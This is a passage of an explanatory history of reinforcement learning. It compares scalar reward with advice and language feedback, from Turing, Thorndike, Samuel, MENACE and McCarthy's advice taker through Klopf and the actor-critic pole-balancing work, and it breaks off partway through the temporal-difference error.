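# Why reinforcement learning learns from a single number, and the attempts to add advice and language

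## Reward, advice and how much each can tell a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher numbers more likely. Researchers call this number the *reward*, or the *scalar reward* when they want to stress that it is a single number. They have used the method to build programs that play Go, and companies use it to train the language models behind chatbots.

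Human teachers normally do more than give marks. They point out mistakes, show how the thing is done and explain why. People were asking whether machines should get any of this help before reinforcement learning was a field, and a few terms and a little arithmetic make the question easier to follow.

### A maze with ten forks

A robot in a maze must turn left or right at each of ten successive forks. The passages never rejoin and the robot cannot turn back, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible routes, exactly one of which leads out.

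The robot is the *agent* and the maze is its *environment*. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, here a position in the maze, and an *action* is a left or right turn. The robot earns a reward of 1 if its tenth turn takes it out of the maze, and 0 for every other move. The next state and reward depend only on the robot's current position and the turn it takes, so the maze is a very simple *Markov decision process*, the field's standard model of a task.

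A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Flipping a coin at every fork is a policy, and so is always turning left. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. If R1, R2, R3 and so on are the rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

G = R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight out receives its reward of 1 on the tenth move, for a return of 0.9^9, or about 0.39. Without discounting, the return is 1.

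A *value function* estimates the expected return from each state under a given policy. For the coin-flipping robot, with no discounting, the value at the last fork on the correct route is 1/2, its chance of getting out from there. The value is 1/4 one fork earlier and 1/1,024 at the entrance. It is 0 anywhere past a wrong turn. A robot with a table of these values could get out at once by always taking the turn that leads to the higher value. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are ways of estimating such a table from experience.

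That is hard when the experience consists of failures. Suppose the robot reaches a dead end with a total of zero. At least one of its ten turns was wrong, but the zero doesn't show which. The problem of working out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a result is called *credit assignment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019) traces the name to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher.

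### Grades and instructions

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, described the field's characteristic feedback in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM. Sutton called this feedback evaluative, as opposed to instructive. The learner finds out whether an action was good or bad in a given situation, but gets no "instructions about what you should have done". Barto added that this makes trial and error a form of search.

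*Evaluative feedback* is a judgement of how good an action was that does not indicate what would have been better. It depends on what the learner did. A robot that never turns right at a fork never gets a grade for doing so. It has to explore, because it cannot tell from a decent grade for turning left whether left is the best choice. *Instructive feedback* is information about what the right action was or would be, such as "left at the fourth fork", which is equally true and useful whatever the robot tried.

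Giving rewards requires little knowledge of how to do the task. Barto compares the source of reward to a film critic, who may mark a film down by comparing it with a better one, but may also just be dissatisfied, with no idea what the film should have been. The critic could even go by an audience's reactions without seeing the film. Barto regards this as a key strength of the approach. In the maze, someone who has never seen the floor plan can stand at the exit and give perfectly accurate rewards. An instructor has to know the way and can teach only routes they already know, whereas a learner that generates its own attempts may find one that nobody knew.

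In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the program also often receives a number after each attempt. That number is an error, the distance between the program's output and the correct output. Somebody must supply the correct output before the error can be calculated, whereas a reward can be given without it.

Plenty of feedback falls between these two extremes. "Your first wrong turn was at the fourth fork" evaluates what the robot did, but because there are only two ways to turn, the robot can also infer the right one. *Advice* is a teacher's suggestion about what to do, which the learner may refine or override through experience. It can be vague or partly wrong ("keep left early on") and still save a lot of time, provided the learner can check it against results.

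### Turing's argument of 1950

Alan Turing sketched a machine with pleasure and pain inputs in 1948. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he explained why such inputs would not be enough.

Turing proposed building a thinking machine by writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, because imitating an adult mind looked like too much work. The machine would not need legs or eyes, since Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Turing began with reward and punishment, which he defined without referring to feelings. An event becomes less likely to recur if it came shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely if it came shortly before a reward signal. He had taught one "child machine" a few things this way, but his method was too unorthodox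 for him to consider the experiment a real success.

Rewards and punishments, he went on, "can at best be a part of the teaching process". The reason is a count. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. Each signal is one of two things, so it carries at most one binary digit, or *bit*. Turing's illustration is "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. A child who could discover the text only by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. (Pinning down one letter out of 26 equally likely ones takes between four and five answers, and the poem runs to forty lines.)

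Turing therefore called for "unemotional" channels, which would send the pupil messages that are not themselves pleasant or painful. The teacher still uses rewards and punishments first, to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and then sends orders through the unemotional channels. This training requires some rewards, but afterwards the language greatly reduces how many more the teacher needs.

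Turing also sketched how an order might turn into an action in a machine with built-in logical inference. The machine stores several kinds of proposition, including established facts, conjectures, statements by an authority and imperatives. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records as an established fact that the teacher said so. It combines this with another stored fact, that everything the teacher says is true, and derives the imperative itself. The builders have designed the machine to carry out any imperative classed as well established, so it starts the homework.

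Some of Turing's imperatives concern reasoning itself. At each step, a logical system permits a very large number of valid moves, and the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. His example is a rule against using a slower method once another has been proved quicker. A teacher might supply this rule, or the machine might arrive at it by induction. A single sentence like this can apply to many situations, while a reward applies only to what has just happened.

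The bound limits only what a teacher can convey through reward and punishment. A pupil can also learn from its surroundings. A draught from the exit would help the robot although nobody sent it. Cameron Freer, Daniel Roy and Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012), read the unemotional channels this way, as patterns in the learner's observations that have no direct link to eventual success or failure. Their reading is broader than Turing's text, where the channels carry a teacher's orders, but it fairly corrects the view that the argument sets a limit on trial-and-error learning in general.

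### Ten bits, ten questions, 512 attempts

In the maze, a reward can convey far less information than Turing's ceiling allows. At the start, all 1,024 routes are equally likely. One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Narrowing 1,024 routes to one takes ten halvings, so naming the correct route conveys log2(1,024) = 10 bits. A teacher could write the route as ten letters, each L or R.

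Now take away the teacher and leave only the reward. The robot tries a whole route and finds out whether it led outside. If it never repeats a failure, it is equally likely to succeed on the first attempt, the second, or any other up to the 1,024th, and the average is 512.5. (A robot that keeps no record and flips coins every time needs 1,024 on average.) The first trial almost certainly fails, and a failure eliminates one route out of 1,024, which is worth about 0.0014 bits. A success is worth the full 10 bits but has a probability of 1/1,024. Weighting the two gives the average yield of the first trial:

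(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

Finally, suppose the robot can ask yes/no questions of someone who knows the route. If it asks whether the route starts with a left, either answer leaves 512 candidates. A question about the second fork leaves 256, and ten answers leave one.

Trials and questions both produce a yes or no, but the result of a trial is much easier to predict. If a question splits the candidates evenly, its answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so it provides a full bit, and ten such answers provide the ten bits required. A trial amounts to asking "Is it exactly this route?", and the answer is nearly always no. Trials become more informative as candidates run out, so dividing 10 by 0.011 overstates the number needed; over the whole search they average about 0.02 bits each. If anything, Turing's comparison with Twenty Questions overstates how much a learner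 gets from reward, because in that game the pupil gets to choose good questions.

How much information a trial provides also depends on the learner. A robot that already has nine turns right and is unsure of the tenth will succeed half the time, so its next trial provides one bit, about ninety times as much as the novice's first.

A reward can be a single number and still carry more information than pass or fail. Suppose the robot's score were the number of correct turns, from 0 to 10. The first attempt would then yield about 2.7 bits, and a robot that changed one turn at a time and watched the score rise or fall would get out by the eleventh attempt at the latest. But anyone who can count the correct turns must already know the route and could have given it to the robot in ten letters, whereas the watcher at the exit knows only whether the robot passed or failed.

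Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out a general version of this puzzle, in which a learner must find a hidden sequence of L steps with S options at each step. They measure difficulty by, roughly, the longest possible run of attempts in which the learner can't work out the reward of each attempt from the feedback on earlier ones. The last two columns below are calculated from their formulas, ignoring constant factors.

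| Feedback after an attempt | Difficulty grows as | 2 options, 10 steps | 20 options, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step was right | S^L | 1,024 | about 10 trillion |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 20 | 200 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 | 10 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 | 1 |

Most of the gain is between the first and second rows, and it comes just from locating the mistake. In the two-way maze, a robot that is told where it first went wrong gets out in six attempts on average. Each fork has an even chance of being wrong when the robot first tests it, so the robot fails five times on average before it succeeds.

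These results assume that the learner can interpret the feedback and that it is not systematically misleading. Verbal feedback does not always carry more information than a reward. In a coin-guessing example from the same paper, the feedback "match" or "miss" carries one bit, as a reward does, while a remark such as "the coin seems tail-heavy" carries more. If the feedback is random text, the difficulty is infinite.

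*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, makes a count like Turing's for two ways of training language models. In supervised learning, the model gets a correction on every token (a word or piece of a word), so the information grows with the length of the text. Policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning, makes whole attempts more or less likely according to their scores, and each attempt supplies a roughly constant amount of information however long it is. For attempts of thousands of tokens, that is about a thousand times less information per token than in supervised learning. In one experiment, the company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt.

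If so little information comes in, a small part of the model should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing the model and training only a small add-on. The smallest add-on had about 3 million adjustable numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion, and it learned as well as the full model did. This result fits the argument, but the argument assumes one bit per attempt, which the experiment did not measure.

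Yet this training works, even though each score carries so few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before a single score arrives. Part of the answer is probably that a language model, like the robot with nine turns right, starts reinforcement learning with much of what it needs. It has already read a vast amount of text, so it often has a fair chance of passing. Another part is that bits measure how much uncertainty a message removes, not how useful it is to remove it, so one bit about whether a proof is correct may matter more than a thousand about its wording.

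### Stating a goal and teaching it

A reward of "1 for getting out, 0 otherwise" specifies the goal perfectly, since without discounting, the policy with the highest expected return is the one that gets out. But it teaches the route very poorly. People arguing about reward often confuse how well it specifies the goal with how well it teaches, and the two questions need separate answers.

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether that reward is all the learner should receive while it learns. Xu and colleagues separate the goal from what the learner receives. In their set-up, a reward defines how well the learner is doing, but the learner never sees it and has to work from the feedback alone.

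The opposite combination is also coherent. Someone may doubt that the quality of an essay can be reduced to a number and still train a program on marks out of ten, because marks are easier to produce than a detailed critique. Turing's argument concerns only the second question, the limit on what a teacher can convey by reward and punishment, and it would hold even if every goal could be written as a sum of rewards.

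## Machines taught by reward and programs taught by statements, 1911 to 1983

Turing wanted one machine to take both rewards and orders. For the next thirty years, researchers mostly built machines that took one or the other. Some used an idea from animal psychology to build devices that adjusted themselves after success or failure. Others wrote programs that accepted statements and reasoned from them. Researchers in the two groups knew one another (Minsky and John McCarthy spoke at the same conference in 1958), but their machines had little in common.

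### Thorndike's law of effect

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a catch. A cat would claw and bite at everything until some movement happened to open the door. On later trials it made fewer useless movements, and eventually it went straight to the one that worked.

Thorndike's *law of effect*, which Barto quotes from a 1911 book, turns this into a general rule. An animal makes several responses to the same situation. If satisfaction closely follows one of them, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes.

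Barto reads the law as a simple way to combine search with memory. The cat searches by trying things and links what it finds to a particular situation, so it has less searching to do next time. Thorndike called this "learning by selecting and connecting". Psychologists have since revised the law, partly because reward and punishment differ in their effects. The law appeals to machine builders because the cat doesn't have to understand the catch and nobody has to explain it. It also puts every outcome on one scale, from discomfort to satisfaction, which an engineer can replace with a signal.

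### Turing's machine of 1948

Turing's pleasure-pain machine, which he called a P-type, starts with an incomplete program. When it reaches a situation where the program specifies no action, it picks one at random and writes it in as a tentative entry. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

Cancelling all the tentative entries at once makes learning slow. In the maze with ten forks, the machine receives pain at every dead end and pleasure at the exit. A dead end wipes out all ten turns, although nine of them may have been right, and the machine goes back to choosing at random. It needs 1,024 attempts on average, no better than a robot that keeps no record. A teacher could instead send a signal after every turn, with the machine returning to the entrance after a wrong one, but the teacher would have to know the route. Only one entry at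 a time would then be tentative, so pleasure would fix a single correct turn and pain would delete a single wrong one. Each fork would take two signals on average, and the whole maze about twenty.

Turing had no computer to try it on, so he used "paper machines", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in *Child machines*. A paper machine was a person who followed a set of rules using paper, pencil and rubber. Turing's training method included leaving the pain signal on continuously while the machine ran. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and he found the attempt disappointing. He thought a P-type could probably learn to act as a universal machine, one able to run any program, but not easily without a systematic external memory.

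The 1948 design already had a second kind of input, "sense stimuli", which carry neither pleasure nor pain. Proudfoot identifies these with the unemotional channels that Turing asked for two years later. Turing also expected an educated machine to need fewer pleasure and pain signals. It would learn to treat some conditions as desirable or undesirable because they had regularly accompanied pleasure or pain. Once it had learned what an angry look meant, the schoolmaster would no longer need the cane. In present-day terms, the machine would have learned a value function. Because the look predicts punishment, the machine could correct itself before being punished.

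### Samuel's checkers program

The first machines taught by reward were electromechanical. By 1951 Claude Shannon had built Theseus, a mouse that found its way through a maze by a kind of reinforcement learning. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated reward learning in a neural network on a digital computer, and Minsky described a similar analogue network in his Princeton doctoral dissertation.

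The most successful of these early learners was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel of IBM described in 1959. It looked several moves ahead and used a *scoring polynomial*, a weighted sum of board features such as the difference in pieces, to score the positions it could reach. It improved by playing against itself and changing the weights.

Samuel needed a way to change the weights before the game ended, and the program did this by *backing up* scores. Suppose it is choosing between two moves. After the first, the opponent has two possible replies, leading to positions that the polynomial scores at 6 and 1. After the second, the replies lead to positions scored at 4 and 3. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the first move is worth 1 and the second 3. It plays the second move, and 3 becomes the backed-up score of the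 current position.

Suppose that the polynomial, applied directly to the current position, had given 5. Looking ahead has shown that this is 2 points too high, so the program adjusts its weights to lower the direct score. Barto quotes Samuel as saying that the aim was to make the current score "look like that calculated for the terminal board positions" of the most likely line of play. The program therefore gets a correction at every move, even though each game has only one result.

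But the corrections come from the program's own evaluations. If the polynomial scored every position zero, its scores would always be consistent, so the program would make no corrections and never learn to play. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight on piece advantage, which correlates highly with winning. Samuel, who knew the game, had chosen piece advantage himself, and it guided learning much as an explicit reward does in later programs.

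In 1961 Minsky described the credit assignment problem that Samuel had faced. Each win or loss in a game follows a great many decisions, including the program's internal decisions about what to consider and what to ignore. Samuel's solution was to have the program predict its prospects during the game. If they fall sharply between the twelfth move and the thirteenth, the mistake is probably near there, even if the game lasts another thirty moves.

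### Matchboxes, counters and a pole on a cart

Donald Michie had discussed child machines with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, and decided to devote his life to machine intelligence. In the early 1960s he built a learning machine out of matchboxes, called MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts-And-Crosses Engine. It had a box for each position it might face. Michie treated rotations and reflections of the board as the same position, so he needed only about 300 boxes. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square. To make a move for the machine, an operator shook the box for the current position and took out a bead at random.

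If the machine won the game, the operator returned each bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one more, and after a loss, kept the beads. The empty board has only three distinct opening moves (centre, corner and side), so the first box began with four beads of each of three colours. By the machine's fourth move, only three squares are free, and each box for that move began with one bead per free square.

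| Chance of choosing the same move again | First-move box | Fourth-move box |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 of 12 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| After a win | 7 of 15 (47%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| After a draw | 5 of 13 (38%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| After a loss | 3 of 11 (27%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

The rule applies the law of effect using beads. Each box is a situation, the mix of colours records how strongly each response is connected with it, and a win strengthens the connection more than a draw does. The unequal numbers of beads also give a rough answer to Minsky's question. A single loss removes the fourth move but barely changes the first. This makes sense because a late move is more likely to have lost the game. But a machine that blunders early and then defends perfectly still loses the beads for all its good moves.

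*Learning automata*, which date back to the work of the Russian mathematician and physicist M. L. Tsetlin in the early 1960s, are simpler still. One such automaton chooses between two levers and has six internal states, numbered 1 to 6. In states 1 to 3 it pulls the left lever, and in states 4 to 6 the right. A reward moves it one step away from the middle, and a penalty moves it one step towards the middle or across it. An automaton in state 1 therefore needs three penalties in a row before it changes levers, so one or two unlucky penalties won't make it switch from a good lever. Mathematicians studied such devices extensively. In this basic form, an automaton selects actions without connecting them to situations, so it can learn which lever is better overall but not that the better lever depends on the situation.

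Michie and R. A. Chambers went further in 1968 with BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. They divided the possible situations into 225 regions, according to the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole. For each region the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it favoured the push with the better record. Its only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had run out of track. A push made 100 steps before that signal scored better than one made two steps before it.

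### Learning with a critic

In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff built ADALINE, one of the best-known early neural networks. It learned to classify patterns from examples that a person had labeled with the right answer, and after each example it moved its output closer to that answer. In 1973 Widrow, Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra altered the procedure so that it could learn without right answers, and called the new version "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher.

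They tried it on blackjack, where the player repeatedly chooses between taking another card and standing. If the network won a hand, it was trained with each choice it had made as the right answer. If it lost, it was trained with the opposite choices. This turns an evaluation into instructions, which are often wrong because a sensible choice can lose to a lucky dealer. Over many hands, good choices win more often than bad ones, and the errors tend to cancel out. The method depends on having only two choices. With ten, learning that one was bad would leave nine candidates for the right answer.

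Barto calls this paper an isolated foray. By the late 1970s, when he and Sutton reviewed the early literature, AI researchers were doing little work on trial-and-error learning. Barto gives two reasons for this.

The word "error" led researchers to confuse trial and error with error correction, the method of supervised learning, so they could believe they were still studying trial and error after they had stopped. In 1960 Widrow and Hoff compared ADALINE to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation", but their algorithm used the known answers to compute the direction in which to change the network, without any trial and error. Farley and Clark also shifted towards supervised learning. Their 1954 network learned from reward, but near the end of the paper they looked forward to systems that would classify and generalise, and their next paper, in 1955, was entirely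 about that.

The other reason is that AI turned away from learning. Most researchers came to favour *symbolic AI*, in which programs manipulate explicit statements and rules. They regarded trial and error as a typical "weak method", a general-purpose procedure that uses little knowledge about the problem.

Barto was there and read the papers, and the quotation from Widrow and Hoff shows that able people used the wrong name for their work. This is weaker evidence about why the field developed as it did. Farley and Clark may simply have found classification more interesting, or easier. Widrow's group clearly understood the difference by 1973 and still didn't start a movement. The second reason probably explains more, since it also applies to people like Michie, who were never confused and remained in a minority.

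### McCarthy's advice taker

McCarthy presented one of the founding proposals of symbolic AI in December 1958 at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, for which Turing had written his 1948 report. The published version, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), described an *advice taker*, a program that people would improve by making statements to it about its situation and what they wanted. They would need to know little or nothing about how the program worked inside.

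The advice taker would store what it was told as sentences in formal logic and deduce new sentences from them. Some conclusions would be declarative, like "I can walk to the car". Others would be imperative, and the program would carry these out.

McCarthy's example is a trip to the airport. The program has the following premises:

- I am at my desk, and the desk and the car are both at home.
- Home and the airport are both in the county.
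- I can walk between any two places at home, and drive between any two places in the county.
- I want to be at the airport.

In about two dozen steps, the program deduces that driving would get it from home to the airport, that it must be at the car to drive, and that it can get to the car by walking. It concludes with `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, an instruction to walk from the desk to the car.

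The sentence about driving shows that a teacher using language can state many facts at once. McCarthy pointed out that a program could instead store a separate fact for every pair of places ("it is possible to drive from my home to the airport"), but that nobody remembers all of those. The one general sentence covers all 499,500 pairs in a county with 1,000 known places.

McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do. But he argued that a program could not learn something unless it was first capable of being told it, so he started with programs that could be told facts.

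Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said in *Discussion of the Paper* that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". His main objection was that a machine with countless millions of facts in its memory would have to find the few it needed as premises. People often fail at this, and he doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for a given problem. He also thought that the conclusion about the traveller didn't follow from the premises, which left out the time. The traveller might do better to call a taxi or cancel the flight. Bar-Hillel said that making the argument sound would increase its complexity by many orders of magnitude.

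McCarthy replied that the example was meant to show the kinds of reasoning involved, not to be a practical problem. He said the logic had to be faultless, but nobody could guarantee the premises. They disagreed mainly about scale. McCarthy held that the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the small example and that a program which solved them could be scaled up easily, while Bar-Hillel thought the difficulties lay in the scale.

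Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine perception, defended McCarthy on different grounds. He argued that the program would not work at first and McCarthy would have to change it, so the important question was whether small changes could make it work. This is close to trial and error, except that the programmer does the learning. If the advice taker walked to the car and found a flat tyre, someone could tell it about the tyre, but the design had no procedure for revising a premise when a plan based on it failed.

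For some years the advice taker remained largely a formalism. *The Advice Taker and GPS* (Huberman, 1965), a Stanford memo, discussed how to solve problems written in McCarthy's notation with the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. That program used *means-ends analysis*, in which it compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. Huberman also proposed revising McCarthy's definitions of "can" and "cause", so even the basic vocabulary was not yet settled.

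### Turning "avoid taking points" into a move

Few people tried to build programs that took advice until the late 1970s, when *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, created a demand for ways to get human knowledge into a computer. One group chose the card game Hearts. In each round, called a trick, four players each play a card in turn, matching the suit of the first card if they can, and whoever plays the highest card of that suit takes all four. Each heart taken adds one point to a player's score, the queen of spades adds thirteen, and the lowest score wins.

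In the card game Hearts, the advice "avoid taking points" is clear, but a computer can't do much with it because it doesn't say which card to play. In *Operationalizing Heuristics*, Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979) used the term *operationalisation* for turning an expression that is well defined but gives no procedure into one that a machine can execute.

Mostow's program FOO (First Operational Operationaliser) worked on exactly this advice. *Example Learning System*, a page of lecture notes from Cardiff University, follows the derivation:

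1. A person writes the advice as an expression in the programming language LISP: `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`.
2. FOO replaces "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions. The goal is now that, while each player plays a card and the winner takes the trick, I do not take points.
3. This depends on how the trick turns out, which I don't know when I play. FOO looks at each part of the trick to see where I could take points. Playing a card cannot do it, so the danger must lie in the winner's taking of the cards.
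4. FOO compares "the winner takes a card" with "I take a card that carries points". The two describe the same event if I am the winner and the card is a point card. The goal becomes: do not win a trick that has points in it.
5. I still don't know who will win. After a few more steps, FOO arrives at something it can do: if I am following suit and the trick may contain points, play a low card.

Suppose the first player leads the seven of clubs and FOO holds the two, the nine and the king. Under the final rule, it plays the two. The rule only partly carries out the advice it came from, since playing a low card makes winning the trick less likely but doesn't always prevent it. If FOO held only the nine and the king, it would play the nine and might still take the trick.

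Some advice refers to things the player can't see. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, gives the example of not leading a suit that an opponent has run out of. The program can't see the opponents' hands, so it needs a substitute it can compute, such as a count of the cards played. If eight clubs have been played and the program holds four, only one is left among three opponents, so at least two of them have none.

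The same paper describes BAR, a successor that chose its transformations by means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver. The General Problem Solver used a hand-written table of differences. BAR instead analysed the transformations to see which sequences might help, so Mostow could add new transformations without rewriting the problem-solver. Different sequences could turn the same piece of advice into very different procedures. BAR reduced the number of alternatives about a thousandfold compared with an earlier program, but a person still had to choose among the remaining plans.

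### The five stages of taking advice

In 1981 Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and Mostow placed this work in a broader account of how people and machines acquire skills. *Automated Advice Taking*, from the same Cardiff notes, divides the process into five stages: request, interpret, operationalise, integrate and evaluate.

A program can *request* advice in general terms, but a request for help with a specific gap in its knowledge is more useful. To make one, the program must first detect the gap. *Interpreting* the advice means translating it into an internal representation. Mostow and Hayes-Roth had planned for a system that accepted natural language, but in the FOO derivation a person did the translation, so the program never had to handle an ambiguous sentence. Most of the effort in the derivation went into *operationalising* the advice.

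To *integrate* a new piece of advice, a program has to combine it with the advice it already has and check for redundancy and contradiction. Contradictions are easy to find in Hearts. A player who takes every point card in a hand escapes the penalty and passes it to the others, so in some hands "avoid taking points" is the wrong advice. Either a person has to specify when each rule applies, or the program has to work it out.

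The last stage is to *evaluate* the new knowledge for errors. FOO's rule of playing low can leave a player holding the king of clubs late in the hand, when opponents who have run out of clubs can throw their hearts on it. Experienced players often get rid of high cards early, while everyone still has clubs and a trick is unlikely to contain points. A player could discover the flaw by following FOO's rule for a few dozen hands and keeping score.

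Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow saw the need for something like this. In their account, following advice gives the learner only an initial capability. The learner then tries it out, gets unexpected or undesirable results, works out which piece of knowledge was at fault, repairs it and tries again. But FOO and BAR only converted advice into a procedure. The proposed repair also required reasoning about a particular failure, which is difficult in a game where good play often loses through bad luck. MENACE and the learning automata dealt with luck by accumulating many results.

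The machines taught by reward could not take advice in sentences. Someone who noticed that MENACE kept missing chances to win could open the right matchbox and add beads for the winning square. But the rule "complete a line of three whenever you can" applies to many boxes, and the operator would have had to find each one and add the beads by hand. FOO was built to take general statements of that kind, but it did not learn from its results, so it could have followed a bad one through a thousand losing hands without changing its play.

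## How a single number came to define reinforcement learning, 1972 to 1998

Trial-and-error learning returned to AI through a theory about brain cells. A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, believed that neurons seek pleasure and avoid pain. Sutton recalled in Communications of the ACM that Klopf also thought machine learning had turned into pattern recognition and lost the idea of an agent. Klopf got the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts, and Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher to help find out whether the theory was worth pursuing. Sutton, who had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and written to him, joined about a year later as a graduate student.

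In their 1981 report on the project, Barto and Sutton treated a single measure of success as a simplification. By 1992 Sutton had made it part of the definition of the field.

### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, started from an analogy between brains and societies. Both are networks of similar units that change with experience and keep working when some units die. If a neuron is to a brain what a person is to a society, and if people aim at happiness in everything they do, as Aristotle held, then perhaps a neuron is a hedonist too. Klopf admitted that this argument was less than rigorous and said he would not have taken it so far without support from experiments on nerve cells and conditioning.

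He proposed that excitation is pleasure for a neuron and inhibition is pain. In this scheme, which applies Thorndike's law of effect to a single cell, the input that reaches a neuron in the few seconds after it fires counts as the consequence of firing. If that input is mostly excitation, the excitatory connections that helped make the neuron fire grow stronger, and it will fire more readily in similar circumstances. If the input is mostly inhibition, the inhibitory connections that were active grow stronger instead.

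Klopf's neuron maximises one quantity, excitation minus inhibition. The subtraction puts pleasure and pain on a common scale, which Klopf called "the single bidirectional dimension necessary to analyse mental phenomena".

Most biologists at the time thought that living things aim at *homeostasis*, a steady state such as a constant body temperature. Klopf regarded homeostasis as a means to maximising some quantity, and he coined the word *heterostasis* for the condition in which that quantity is as large as possible. Unlike a thermostat, which has nothing left to do once the room reaches the right temperature, a maximiser can always look for something better, but only if it has a scale on which to compare what it finds.

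### The separate reward line

Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, compared two kinds of search. A person looking up a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, because they already know what they are looking for. A person looking for the most expressive adjective for a phrase can't recognise the best one on sight and would ideally compare it with all the others. Error correction works for the first kind of search, but Barto and Sutton wanted a machine that could do the second. They concluded that earlier researchers had hardly studied such machines.

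Klopf's own design caused trouble because the same input both triggers the neuron and rewards it. If a neuron's input happens to be slightly positive after it fires, its excitatory connections grow stronger. This makes its later input more positive, which strengthens the connections again, until the neuron is useless. Using the change in input as the reward, instead of its level, largely fixed this. But the two roles also conflicted. When a neuron is rewarded for correctly staying quiet, the reward is excitation, which makes it fire.

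Barto and Sutton therefore tried giving reward its own input line. On some simple tasks, elements with this separate line did better than the best elements based on Klopf's design. They called this evidence "hardly conclusive", but they kept the separate line in their later work. In the 1981 version, the environment presents a situation, waits for an action and sends back what they called a scalar evaluation.

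Barto and Sutton also had to decide what makes one outcome better than another. Any two outcomes can be compared on a single measure of success, but when there are several measures, one outcome may win on one and lose on another, and it may not be clear what "best" means. They knew that a branch of decision theory dealt with such cases, and thought it extremely relevant to networks of goal-seeking parts, since each part has its own interests. But "for our present purposes" they restricted themselves to problems in which every pair of outcomes is comparable.

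They introduced the sum in a similar way. Late in their chapter on learning rules, they proposed a harder problem in which an action affects the situation that comes next, so a learner may have to accept low payoffs for a while to reach high ones. Because the payoff at any one moment is then a poor guide, they used "simply the sum" of the payoffs already received and those still expected, and mentioned the average payoff as a near equivalent. They also assumed that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and said that researchers could relax this assumption later. Their proposal already contained most of what would become the standard model, though they made few claims for it.

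### Balancing a pole on one signal

The best-known test of the new learning rules was balancing a pole on a cart, the problem Michie and Chambers had used for BOXES. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used two neuron-like elements to tackle it. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, extended the system to larger networks and described the task in detail. At every step the program pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It receives −1 if the pole tips more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track, and 0 otherwise.

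So the program gets no feedback on its pushes until it fails, by which time it may have made hundreds of them. To deal with this delay, Barto, Sutton and Anderson divided the work between an *actor*, which chooses the pushes, and an *adaptive critic*, which learns to predict failure.

The critic's prediction is a value function. With γ = 0.95, the return is −1 one step before a failure, −0.95 two steps before, −0.95² (about −0.90) three steps before, and about −0.08 fifty steps before.

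The critic does not know these numbers at the start. It learns them by comparing each prediction with the one that follows. Suppose the system moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward R. The critic had predicted V(s). It now has the reward in hand and a fresh prediction V(s′) for what remains, so it can calculate the difference:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

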